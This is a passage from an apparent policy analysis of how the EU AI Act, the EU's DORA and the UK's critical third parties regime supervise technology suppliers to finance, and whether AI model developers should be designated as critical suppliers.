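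The Act tries to secure the first step through contracts. The maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs. Suppliers of most other open-source components are exempt from this rule, but suppliers of open foundation models are not. The rule applies only from December 2027, and it leaves open what happens if a large provider offers a small software firm a few general pages and refuses to negotiate. The fines for breaching the rule give the provider some reason to offer more.

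The right to exclude high-risk uses is more troublesome. A provider that has never tested its system on loan applications has a good reason to forbid that use, and it would be unfair to force the provider to help every customer who ignored the warning. But the exclusion also lets a provider earn money from lenders while avoiding the duties that come with lending. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software suppliers have sometimes made users responsible for managing risks that the users had little practical control over.

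A legislator could reduce this problem by requiring providers to enforce the exclusions they rely on. A provider that kept selling to a customer it knew was scoring loan applications would lose the exemption and have to hand over the documentation. In many cases, the provider would know from the customer's account name, such as "Loan Assistant", without inspecting applicants' data. Lenders would then either get the information or find out early that they needed another supplier. If every leading provider excluded lending, however, lenders would have no alternative, and the legislator would have to decide whether to compel the providers to serve them or accept that lenders should not use these models to judge applicants.

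## Supervising critical suppliers directly: the EU's DORA

A single lender is unlikely to get information or better terms from a large supplier that refuses to negotiate. The EU was already addressing this problem in finance before banks began to rely on foundation models. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to about 22,000 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. DORA sets rules for these companies' operational resilience, which is their ability to keep important services running through a disruption and to restore them afterwards. It also lets European authorities directly supervise their most important technology suppliers.

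### Why checking suppliers one bank at a time fell short

Before DORA, EU law had only general rules on outsourcing, and each bank had to check its own suppliers. According to the preamble to DORA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022), banks often struggled to negotiate the terms their regulators expected because technology companies sold standard services to all kinds of customers. Some banks had audit rights in their contracts but found them hard to use. Many contracts also gave banks no good way to monitor their suppliers' subcontractors.

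Better contracts would have solved only part of the problem. Suppose the 400 lenders are all EU banks, and each sensibly picks the same cloud company because it has the best record. A supervisor who inspects the banks one at a time will find nothing wrong, but one failure at the cloud company could stop all 400. National supervisors generally had neither the mandate nor the tools to measure this kind of dependence. If each had inspected the cloud company separately, the company would have faced many overlapping inspections, and still no supervisor would have seen the whole risk.

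DORA adds supervision of the suppliers on which many financial firms depend, but does little to reduce that dependence. The European Union decided against capping how much business a firm may give to one supplier because it thought rigid caps could hinder business and restrict freedom of contract.

Early figures suggest that suppliers deserve this attention. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of failures in information and communication technology (ICT) to third parties, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Banque de France, said that 60% of the major incidents reported to French supervisors were connected with outside providers, according to První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií* (2026). His figure includes indirect connections, which may explain much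 of the difference.

### How a supplier comes under direct supervision

DORA gives the job of choosing suppliers to the three European Supervisory Authorities. They are the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The procedure has five steps:

1. Every financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for technology services and marks those that support a critical or important function. Roughly, this means a function whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its ability to obey the law. The firm reports to its own supervisor at least once a year.
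2. The three authorities combine this information and assess which suppliers are critical.
3. They notify each supplier of the result. It has six weeks to respond with a reasoned statement, and the authorities may then ask for more information.
4. The authorities make the formal designation. Supervision starts within a month of the notice, and the supplier must tell its financial customers.
5. One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer.

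A supplier's lead overseer depends on which type of financial customer holds the most assets. If a supplier's customers include banks with €6 trillion in assets, insurers with €2 trillion and investment funds with €1 trillion, the European Banking Authority (EBA) takes the role.

The assessment in the second step has to cover four criteria.

| Criterion | What the authorities consider | What it could mean for the lending example |
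|---|---|---|
| Systemic effect | How many financial firms a large failure would affect, and their total assets | 400 small lenders may matter less than a dozen very large banks |
| Importance of the clients | How many systemically important institutions rely on the supplier, and how closely other firms depend on them | A bank that processes payments for other banks adds weight |
| Reliance for critical functions | How many firms depend on the supplier for these functions, directly or through subcontractors | A model provider can count even if the lenders bought their assistants from software firms |
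| Substitutability | Whether real alternatives exist, and how hard it is to move data and work to them | Lenders that could easily switch models make the provider less critical |

Counting indirect reliance is important for model providers because many of their financial customers use their models through another company. But firms can record only the suppliers they know about. If a software firm never tells the lenders it supplies which model it uses, the model's provider may be missing from their registers. The lenders also initially decide whether loan processing with an AI assistant is a critical function, and two similar lenders could decide differently.

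Some suppliers are exempt, including those that mainly serve companies in their own group and those that work in only one member state for firms active only there. A supplier that has not been designated can apply for designation, and the authorities must decide within six months.

A designated supplier from outside the EU has 12 months to set up a subsidiary in the EU. If it doesn't, financial firms must stop using its services. A supplier with an EU subsidiary can still run its services from elsewhere, since DORA does not require anyone to store or process data in the EU.

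### The overseer's powers and their limits

The lead overseer assesses how well the supplier manages the risks it creates for financial firms. It looks at security, continuity of service, data centre protection, governance, testing and incident handling. It also considers how easily customers can take their data and applications elsewhere, because a right to leave is of little use to customers who can't move their data. Each year the overseer writes an oversight plan for the supplier, and the supplier can comment on how the plan would affect customers outside finance.

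A joint examination team carries out much of the oversight of each supplier. Its members must have expertise in technology and operational risk, and they come from the three European authorities and the authorities that supervise the supplier's financial customers.

| Power | What the overseer can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Obtain contracts, policies, audit reports, incident reports and details of outsourced work | The supplier may ignore a simple request; only a formal decision obliges it to answer, and it can appeal |
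| Investigations | Examine and copy records, summon the supplier's representatives, request records of telephone and data traffic | Anyone else can decline an interview |
| Inspections | Enter business premises and seal records | Normally requires reasonable notice; needs the supplier's consent outside the EU |
| Recommendations | Propose changes to security, updates, contract terms or subcontracting | The supplier may decline |
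| Periodic penalties | Charge the supplier for each day it fails to cooperate | At most 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months |

The penalties apply when a supplier withholds information, resists an investigation or inspection, or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. A supplier that cooperates fully can decline to follow a recommendation without incurring these penalties.

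The penalties are also modest. A supplier with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, an average of €100 million a day, faces a maximum penalty of €1 million a day. Over six months that comes to roughly €180 million, or about 0.5% of annual turnover. The daily rate is a fifth of the AI Office's maximum under the EU AI Act. But the lead overseer normally has to publish a penalty, and a supplier that needs banks' trust may care more about the publicity than the money. If a supplier opposes an inspection, banks' supervisors may also require the banks to end their contracts with it.

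Inspections outside the EU are harder to enforce. The supplier must consent, the authority in the other country must not object, and the inspection must be necessary for the overseer's work and directly related to services for EU financial firms. Even then, the overseer cannot seal records or summon representatives there as it can in the EU. If an inspection is impossible, the overseer must work from the documents it has, explain the consequences of not inspecting, and take them into account in its recommendations.

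These limits matter because several of the largest suppliers are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control European regulators would have over cloud providers, even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. The overseer can question and penalise a subsidiary, but that is less help if the engineers who design the service work in Seattle and their employer won't let inspectors in. Cooperation agreements with foreign authorities, such as the one signed with UK regulators in January 2026, can make inspections easier to arrange, but DORA would still require the supplier's consent.

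### What happens when a supplier declines a recommendation

Suppose the EBA finds that a cloud company sends every update to all its customers at once, as CrowdStrike did in 2024, and wants the company to try each update on a small group first. Before recommending this, the EBA must give the company 30 days to explain how the change would affect customers outside finance. The EBA must then adopt the recommendation within three months of finishing the inspection and send it to the company and the supervisors of its financial customers.

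The cloud company has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. If it gives no answer or a poor explanation, the EBA publishes its name and the type of non-compliance, unless publication would cause disproportionate damage or threaten financial stability. Almost five months could pass between the end of the inspection and the company's answer.

The EBA cannot order the company to change how it releases updates, so further pressure has to come through the banks. Their supervisors inform them of the risk, and the banks must take it into account. A bank might move some of its work to another supplier or negotiate the right to delay updates. If it does too little, its supervisor can warn it that a decision may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, the supervisor can order the bank to suspend some or all of its use of the service, or to end the contract.

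Lawmakers had some reason to design it this way. The cloud company also serves hospitals, factories and government departments, and a binding order from a financial authority could change the service for all of them. DORA requires the overseer to minimise disruption to these customers. Leaving the final measures to banks' supervisors limits the authorities' direct power to the financial sector, which they know.

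A threat to suspend a critical supplier's service is less believable because a supplier becomes critical partly when its customers can't easily replace it. If supervisors told 400 lenders to leave their cloud company next week, they could cause the outage they were trying to prevent. The law requires supervisors to consider this danger and to give banks enough time to carry out their exit plans. A partial suspension would be more credible, such as stopping banks from using one unsafe service while letting them keep the rest.

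Coordination is also difficult because the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area, national authorities supervise most smaller ones, and each supervisor decides what its own banks must do. A supplier might therefore lose customers in one country but not in another. The lead overseer can send the supervisors an opinion to encourage a common approach, but the opinion is neither binding nor public. Once an oversight plan is in place, national authorities can take measures concerning the supplier only with the lead overseer's agreement, which reduces duplication but could delay action by a supervisor.

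A cloud company will often find it cheaper to follow a reasonable recommendation than to argue with its banking customers. That incentive grows with the share of its business that comes from finance. A supplier that earns 40% of its revenue from banks has far more to lose than one that earns 2%, even if banks depend equally on both.

### What remains the bank's job

DORA makes each financial firm fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations, however much work it outsources and even if its supplier has been designated as critical. A bank could not excuse a long outage on the grounds that the EBA, as lead overseer, had recently inspected its cloud provider.

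| Stage | What the financial firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before signing | Check the supplier, identify conflicts of interest, and consider whether it could replace the supplier and whether it already relies on it too much |
| In every contract | Specify the service, where the supplier will process data, how the firm gets its data back, help during incidents, and rights to terminate |
| In contracts for critical or important functions | Add measurable performance targets, notice of developments that could affect the service, tested contingency plans, audit rights and a transition period |
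| While using the service | Keep the register current, monitor the supplier, test systems and report major incidents |
| When leaving | Follow a documented exit plan that it has already tested |

These duties address some of the problems that came up in the Bank of England's discussions with UK firms, such as vendors changing products at short notice. A lender that relies on an AI assistant for a critical function could use the notice requirement to insist on a warning before a significant model update. Its contract with the software firm would also need to cover subcontractors, because a subcontractor's warning won't help the lender unless the software firm passes it on.

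Contracts for critical functions must grant unrestricted audit rights, but using those rights takes skill. If a service is technically complex, the bank has to verify that its auditors understand it. DORA lets the smallest firms agree to have an independent third party audit the supplier for them, which saves money. But the supplier appoints that third party, so a small lender should probably ask who pays it and what it is allowed to examine.

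Some larger firms also have to commission simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years, and their critical suppliers must take part. Firms that use the same supplier can share one test if separate tests might harm the supplier's other customers. This is one of the few places where DORA helps deployers examine a shared supplier together.

An exit plan has to identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move its data and services to them. Only an authority that compared the plans would notice if most of the 400 lenders had named the same alternative supplier.

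Under DORA, a financial firm reports major incidents to its own supervisor. A designated supplier has no matching duty to report every major incident to its lead overseer. The overseer checks whether the supplier promptly tells its financial customers about incidents, and it can request the supplier's own incident reports. During a shared outage, the first reports may therefore come from hundreds of banks that know their systems are down but don't know the cause.

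### The first year of direct supervision

The three authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025, designating 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the suppliers' services range from basic infrastructure to business and data services. The authorities used the registers to assess suppliers, notified those that appeared critical, and considered their responses before making final decisions. They must update the list every year.

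Designated suppliers pay for their own supervision. Their fees must cover the overseers' full costs, including the joint examination teams and any independent experts, and each supplier's fee must be proportionate to its turnover. Industry funding seems less likely to create a conflict of interest here than in an American AI regulator, because suppliers cannot choose their overseer or withdraw their funding when they dislike a finding. Even with the fees, public authorities may struggle to hire enough people who understand the technology, since the suppliers compete for those people and can usually pay them more.

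ESMA announced in 2025 that examinations would follow, but DORA makes it hard for outsiders to judge how useful they are. The overseer sends its recommendations to the supplier and the relevant supervisors, and has to make a matter public only in limited cases, such as a penalty or an inadequate response. If a supplier fixes a serious weakness, the public may never hear about it. The authorities report each year to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission on how the framework is working, so lawmakers should be able to learn more than the public.

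Google Cloud had an outage in October 2026 and Microsoft had one in November, about a year after the authorities designated both companies. První zprávy treats the outages as a sign of how exposed European finance remains. The two outages show that designation cannot prevent every failure, but not whether supervision prevented others or whether banks recovered faster because of their new contingency plans.

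Software security has become more urgent as AI tools find weaknesses faster than companies can repair them. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and act on poor patching by large technology companies. DORA expressly allows a lead overseer to make recommendations about patches and updates, but the procedure can take months, so it is poorly suited to a weakness that attackers may exploit within days. It would be more useful for correcting a supplier's habits, such as assigning too few staff to install patches or failing to test them.

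### What officials said about AI developers in December 2026

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, added that AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The authorities had not designated OpenAI or Anthropic and gave no timetable for doing so. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that the officials signalled that DORA "could eventually reach" such companies.

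The officials' prediction is plausible but not yet certain. Most of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models, but the criteria for designation also include how many important services rely on a model and how easily banks could replace it. As banks give AI systems more important work, the designation decision could change within one annual reporting cycle.

DORA already reaches some AI models because designated suppliers sell them. If a bank rents one of Google's models through Google Cloud, the lead overseer can probably examine that service, since it can assess the technology services that a designated supplier provides to financial firms. If the bank rents an OpenAI model through Microsoft, the overseer can question Microsoft and demand its relevant contracts, but it has no power to inspect OpenAI. Two banks could therefore use similar models for the same work, but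 the overseer could directly supervise the model's maker in only one case.

An AI developer could settle the matter by applying for designation, which would oblige the authorities to decide within six months. It might hope to reassure banks that hesitate to depend on a young company, or to have one expert overseer answer questions that many customers now ask separately. But it would have to pay fees and undergo inspections, and banks would keep their own audit rights, so it might save little.

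Without an application, the authorities would have to make the case themselves. They would need registers that identify the developer even when a bank buys its model through a cloud company or software firm, and enough evidence on all four criteria to answer the developer's objections. Business Quarter notes that banks must already consider their dependence on a model's developer when they buy through another supplier. Banks that record those dependencies accurately now will give the authorities much of the evidence they need.

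## Supervising critical suppliers directly: the UK's critical third parties regime

The UK left the EU before DORA became law, so it wrote its own rules for suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. British regulators can order a supplier to change how it works, which European authorities can't do under DORA. But the British regulators can't fine a supplier that disobeys.

### From the first warnings to the first designations

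The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, began monitoring financial firms' reliance on shared suppliers in 2017, and on cloud companies in particular in 2018. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the committee concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few suppliers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly. The government announced its plans in 2022, and Parliament created the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023.

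The Act left the detailed rules to three regulators: the Bank of England; its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They published draft rules in December 2023 and received 62 responses. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that suppliers wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information from their suppliers.

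The final rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it, and for the next eighteen months it designated none. MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year with no firms* reported as the first anniversary approached that there had been no designations, despite warnings from lawmakers.

The Treasury's first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names four regional subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added five more companies, as Wraight reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). BlackRock runs Aladdin, a platform other institutions use to manage investments, and Bloomberg sells financial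 data. Bottomline and Form3 provide payment technology, and Broadridge processes trades and investor communications.

None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out AI models through their cloud services, so the regime may already cover some of the computing those models run on.

### How the Treasury chooses a supplier

The Treasury expects a designation to take about six months from start to finish:

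1. The regulators recommend a supplier. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the idea, it writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond in writing. The Treasury must also consult the regulators and may consult other public bodies.
3. The Treasury weighs the evidence and decides, generally within another three months.
4. It makes regulations that name the company. Parliament neither debates nor approves them.

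Under the amended *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000), the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could "threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the UK economy or the financial system, and the number and type of financial firms that use them.

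A supplier with many customers won't necessarily meet this test. If a company's failure left 400 small lenders without loan assistants for two days, applicants would be inconvenienced, but the lenders' existing customers could still access their money. A payments company that serves only twenty large banks might meet it more easily, because its failure could stop wages and rent from arriving. However, the word "confidence" widens the test, since an outage could frighten the public even if every bank remained solvent.

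The two factors do not include how easily customers could switch to another supplier, which is one of DORA's four criteria. The regulators will probably consider it anyway. In *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects them to consider the available substitutes when they recommend future designations.

From 18 March 2027, many financial firms will have to keep a register of their material third-party arrangements and submit it annually. These registers should provide better evidence of which suppliers are critical. The UK chose its first nine suppliers without them, while the EU collected its registers before choosing any. The largest cloud companies were easy to identify, but a supplier that reaches banks mainly through other companies' products is much harder to spot without that data.

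The regulators will also check from time to time whether each supplier still meets the test, and can recommend that the Treasury remove it from the list.

### What a designated supplier has to do

Six general rules require a supplier to act with integrity, skill and prudence, manage its risks, control its affairs responsibly, and be open with the regulators. These rules resemble the principles that already apply to banks. More specific duties cover the supplier's most important services to the financial sector.

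| Duty | What the supplier has to do | What it could mean for a cloud company that runs loan assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Decide who is responsible for resilience and give the regulators a contact | A named manager answers when the regulators call during an outage |
| Dependency mapping | Record the people, technology, sites and other companies that each service needs | The map shows that the assistants stop if one database becomes unreachable |
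| Scenario tests | Check whether the service could stay within a set limit on disruption during a severe but plausible event | The company simulates the loss of a whole data centre |
| Incident reports | Inform the regulators and affected customers when a serious incident begins, as it develops and after it ends | Lenders learn early whether to call in extra loan officers |
| Annual self-assessment | Explain to the regulators each year how it meets the rules | The company admits that its backup site is too small and describes its plan to enlarge it |
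| Joint exercises | Rehearse its incident plan with a sample of its financial customers | Some of the lenders practise switching to manual processing |

The mapping duty addresses a weakness that the Amazon outage of October 2025 exposed. A blank network address made one database service unreachable, and other services that needed the database also failed. A map could have shown Amazon and the regulators beforehand how much depended on the database, though it would not have corrected the address.

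The UK regime has stricter incident reporting rules for suppliers than DORA, which does not require designated suppliers to report every major incident to their lead overseer. When an outage hits several banks, British regulators should hear from the supplier, which can look for the cause, as well as from the banks that have lost service.

The annual self-assessment is a weaker safeguard because the supplier judges its own work. A supplier that has overlooked a dependency will leave it out of both its map and its assessment. The regulators therefore need ways to check what suppliers tell them.

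### Orders without fines

The regulators can demand documents and information from a supplier and other companies in its group. If they suspect the supplier has broken the rules, they can appoint investigators, and a court can give them a warrant to enter premises.

The regulators can also use skilled-person reviews, in which an outside specialist examines the company and reports to the regulator. The regulator can require the supplier to provide the report or appoint the specialist itself. A review of a cloud company might examine whether its backup systems could handle the load after a failure. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic do something similar, but on terms that each company agreed to. A skilled person's authority comes from the law, so a supplier can't refuse the review.

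The strongest routine power is the direction, a written order to do something or to stop doing it. Suppose the regulators want a cloud company to try each update on a small group of customers before sending it to everyone. Under DORA, the European authorities could only recommend this, and they might wait months to hear whether the company agreed. A British regulator could order the change, with immediate effect if it reasonably considered that necessary. This speed would be an advantage when attackers are about to exploit a weakness. The regulator would first have to consult the other two regulators, and the company could challenge the order before a tribunal.

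An order like this could harm the supplier's other customers. If the supplier holds back a security update and a hospital is hacked as a result, the hospital may want compensation. But under the Act, when a regulator gives a direction to reduce a threat to the financial system, the supplier is immune from claims for damages over what it does to comply, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. The hospital would then bear the loss, though a foreign court might not recognise the immunity.

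If a supplier breaks the rules or ignores a direction, the regulators can:

- publish a statement that it has done so
- stop it from taking on financial customers or from serving existing ones
- stop financial firms from using it
- attach conditions to its services or to firms' use of them.

The Act's chapter on critical third parties does not provide for fines. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, a guide to the regime's documents, lists an enforcement policy with "financial penalties" in its title, but that policy covers the Bank's fining powers in general and can't create a power over suppliers that Parliament didn't grant. Regulators can, however, fine a bank that keeps using a supplier after they have told the bank to stop, because that breaches a requirement of the Act.

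The most severe sanctions are also hard to use. A regulator may impose a ban or a condition only if doing so will not threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. So, as under DORA, the regulators could hardly order every bank to leave a critical supplier at once. They could more plausibly stop a supplier such as Microsoft from signing new financial customers until it fixed a fault. Even that might do more harm to a young bank that needed a cloud supplier than to Microsoft.

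The rules also do not give customers a new way to sue. Another part of the Act lets some people claim damages when a regulated firm breaks its regulator's rules, but Parliament excluded critical third parties from that provision. A lender that loses business in an outage has to rely on its contract, which may cap what the supplier owes.

A supplier's main reason to comply is therefore probably commercial. Banks would notice a public statement that their cloud company had broken resilience rules, and their boards would want an explanation. A supplier with few competitors has less to fear. Morrison Foerster points out that the regulators promise a "proportionate" approach without saying clearly what that will mean in practice, and it will take actual cases to find out.

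### What the regime leaves out

The regime has two limits. First, it covers only systemic services to finance, meaning those whose disruption could threaten the financial system. When the Treasury designates a company, it tells the company which services it considers material, and the regulators review that list periodically. The regulators have no general authority over the rest of the company's business, such as how Amazon runs its shops or how Microsoft supplies hospitals.

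The Act draws the boundary less clearly. It limits the regulators' rules to services for financial firms, but it lets the regulators direct a supplier to do "anything" that would advance their objectives. A supplier could dispute how far that power extends. According to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight applies only to systemic services, not to companies' wider operations.

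A financial firm may not know which services the regime covers, because the FCA's public list names the companies and gives their designation dates but doesn't list their services. Microsoft had been a critical third party for four months when its email, Teams and Copilot failed on 11 November. Its duty to report the outage under these rules would depend on whether the regulators treat any of those products as systemic and how seriously the outage disrupted them.

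The other limit is that banks and other regulated firms keep all their existing duties. A lender still has to check a supplier before signing a contract, manage the risks afterwards and plan for a failure. The regime should make some of this easier, since suppliers have to share information with the firms that rely on them. But a lender that ignores a cloud company's warning about a weak backup site could also find it harder to blame the company for a long outage.

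Designation should not reassure anyone about a supplier's quality. The Treasury told Parliament in a July letter, quoted in HSF Kramer (2026), that designation implies no judgement on "the quality, security or reliability" of the services. A bank must satisfy the regulators to gain authorisation before it can open, but a critical third party is already serving the market when the Treasury designates it, and it may have serious weaknesses that nobody has examined yet.

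Treating designation as a seal of approval could make the original problem worse. Suppose a small lender chooses a designated cloud company over a smaller rival because it assumes the regulators have vetted the company. If hundreds of lenders do the same, even more of the system will depend on one supplier. The regulators' rules forbid suppliers from implying that designation means endorsement. A lender would do better to read designation as a sign that many other firms would be in trouble at the same time if the supplier failed.

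### The dispute over delay

In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. The committee complained that it could not see why the Treasury had been so slow. It also wanted the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to monitor progress and, if necessary, use its formal power to make recommendations to the Treasury.

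The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year, but it did not commit to designating the major AI and cloud companies by then. The minister responsible, Lucy Rigby, would not reveal which companies the Treasury was considering, to protect the integrity of the process.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. She listed the Bank's surveys, meetings with firms and work on simulating how AI agents might trade. She confirmed that an AI supplier could be designated under the regime if the failure of its services would put financial stability at risk. She added that the Treasury was still gathering evidence and that the Financial Policy Committee would keep monitoring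 the regime.

These replies did not satisfy the committee's chair, Meg Hillier. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) reports that she gave the Bank some credit but was perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia". She complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". Anthropic had launched its Mythos model the week before, and experts were warning that it could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software.

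The committee had a good case on cloud companies. The Bank had identified the risk years earlier, the rules had been ready since November 2024, and the Amazon outage had disrupted British banks while the powers were still unused. Designation would have required Amazon to map its dependencies, run tests and report the incident, though it might not have prevented the outage. It is harder to tell who caused the delay. The Treasury allows itself about six months to decide after receiving a recommendation, so the regulators may have been slow too.

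Its case on AI developers was weaker in April. Breeden wrote that, on the available evidence, financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that would present a systemic risk. If that was right, the Treasury would have struggled to conclude that an AI developer's failure could threaten the financial system, as the law requires before it designates any supplier. But Breeden also warned that the risks could grow quickly. If the Treasury waits until the danger is obvious and then takes six months to designate a developer, supervision may start long after banks have come to depend on that developer.

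The Treasury made the cloud designations in July, well before the committee's deadline. Hillier welcomed them and said the committee would now watch how the regulators used their powers. She had softened her position on AI, and now thought only that the government might at some point need to consider designating specific AI firms. With less than four weeks of the year left, the Treasury has not designated any. It keeps its candidates confidential, so it could be considering an AI firm without the public knowing.

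### How the regime compares with DORA

| | UK regime | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' recommendation | The three European Supervisory Authorities |
| Speed | First designations 18 months after the rules took effect; about six months for each case | First designations 10 months after the rules took effect; six weeks for a supplier to respond |
| Binding force | Rules and directions bind the supplier | The supplier may decline a recommendation |
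| Sanctions | Public censure, bans and conditions, but no fines | Daily penalties for failing to cooperate; banks' supervisors can make banks suspend or end their use of the service |
| Number of suppliers | 9 | 19 on the first list |

The UK regime is stronger than DORA when a supplier refuses to fix a weakness. But DORA may be stronger when a supplier refuses to hand over documents, because the EU can penalise it for each day it refuses. British regulators would have to rely on censure, conditions or, if the documents are in the UK, a search warrant.

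Most of the nine companies are foreign. The Treasury designates a particular legal entity instead of a whole corporate group. The entities it chose for Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in Luxembourg and Ireland, and those for BlackRock and Bloomberg are American. The UK does not require them to set up a British subsidiary, whereas DORA requires suppliers from outside the EU to set one up there. This saves the companies some money but leaves the regulators with less to act against in the UK. Their most dependable power over a foreign supplier may be to restrict the British firms that use it.

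The UK regime can cover any kind of supplier, while DORA is limited to information and communication technology, yet the UK has designated fewer suppliers. The number of designations does not measure how strict a regime is. The Treasury intends to keep the UK list short and to include only suppliers whose failure could affect the whole system. A short list lets a small team study each supplier closely, but it leaves more companies for individual banks to check on their own.

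The UK has not yet settled who will pay for this supervision. In the EU, designated suppliers already pay fees that cover the cost of supervising them. On 24 November the British regulators asked for views on how to recover their own costs, with replies due by 19 January 2027. They asked what principles should govern the fees and how to calculate them, and requested figures on income from systemic services. The request also covers companies that expect to be candidates for designation, so an AI developer that thinks it might be designated could help shape the charges.

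### The agreement between the EU and UK authorities

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are on both lists. Without coordination, each company could receive two sets of questions about the same data centre, and each authority might miss something the other had already found.

The British regulators and the three European authorities signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2026 to share information and coordinate their work on critical suppliers. According to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026), it aims to improve oversight across borders and reduce the risks from cyberattacks and outages. Only the EU had designated any suppliers at the time, so the memorandum could do little for joint supervision until the UK made its own designations in July.

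Information sharing should be most useful during an outage that affects both the UK and the EU. If British banks report failed payments and a supplier gives the European authorities a technical explanation, the British regulators can use it without asking the supplier again. The authorities could also compare the supplier's answers and notice if it had described the same backup system differently to each of them.

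A memorandum of this kind does not normally create legal duties, and it can't give either side powers that its own law withholds. The two sides could also disagree. For example, a British regulator might order a cloud company to install an urgent patch everywhere at once, while the company's European lead overseer had recommended testing every update on a small group first. The company would have to follow the British order, because only the order is binding, even if most of the affected customers were in the EU. The memorandum gives the authorities a way to discuss such a conflict before the company has to act, but it doesn't require either of them to change its position.

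## Deciding whether critical-supplier supervision suits AI developers

The companies on the EU and UK lists mostly provide computing, data or payments. An AI developer's product can stay online and still give bad answers. An authority thinking of designating an AI developer therefore has to decide whether the developer meets the conditions and which of its possible failures this supervision would prevent.

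### Putting a developer through the designation questions

For the provider whose model runs the 400 loan assistants, the authority would ask how many financial firms depend on the model, what they use it for, which cloud companies and software firms they get it through, and how easily they could switch.

The number of customers is the easiest part to assess. About three-quarters of the firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models, for example. But that count gives equal weight to a bank that uses a model to draft marketing emails and one that uses it to screen payments for fraud.

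The authority would care much more about the second bank. If fraud screening stopped at several large banks, each would have to release payments unchecked or hold them back, and either choice would affect customers of other banks. The UK survey figures that Wraight reported don't show how much such work depends on foundation models, because they cover every kind of AI.

The other two questions are harder, because the usual records don't answer them well.

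### Models that reach a lender through another company

Suppose 40 of the 400 lenders buy the model directly from its provider, 120 rent it through a cloud company, and 240 get it inside an assistant from one of six software firms. An authority that searched the lenders' contract registers for the provider's name might find only the 40 direct buyers, even though all 400 use the model.

DORA's registers must also include important subcontractors behind services that support critical functions, but lenders can list only the models they know about. A software firm may use several models and change the mix from month to month, or add an AI feature to a product the lender bought years ago, with no new contract to record.

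The authority could get better data by starting with the suppliers. The cloud company's billing records show which customers rent which model, and the authorities already supervise the largest cloud companies. The provider can list the software firms it sells to, and the six firms can list the lenders they supply. None of this requires access to applicants' financial records. However, the authority may have no power to question the software firms. Lenders could fix that by using their contracts to require the firms to disclose the model.

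### Replacements that run but decide differently

Some participants at the Bank of England's roundtables expected switching between AI providers to become harder as firms build models into agents throughout their core business. Changing the technical connection may be the easier part of switching. A software firm can sometimes redirect its requests to another company's model in an afternoon, and its assistant will seem to work normally.

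Replacing the model behind a lender's AI assistant may change the lender's decisions even if the new model ranks applicants in the same order. Suppose the assistant scores applications from 0 to 100 and the lender refuses everyone below 75. If the new model scores each applicant five points lower, the lender will also refuse people who used to score between 75 and 79. If they make up 8% of 10,000 applications a month, that is 800 extra refusals a month, with no error message.

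If this lender noticed the problem, it could solve it by lowering its cut-off to 70. Real models differ less neatly, so some applicants would move up the ranking while others moved down. The software firm's instructions may also depend on how the old model behaved, and any fine-tuning would have to start again on the new one.

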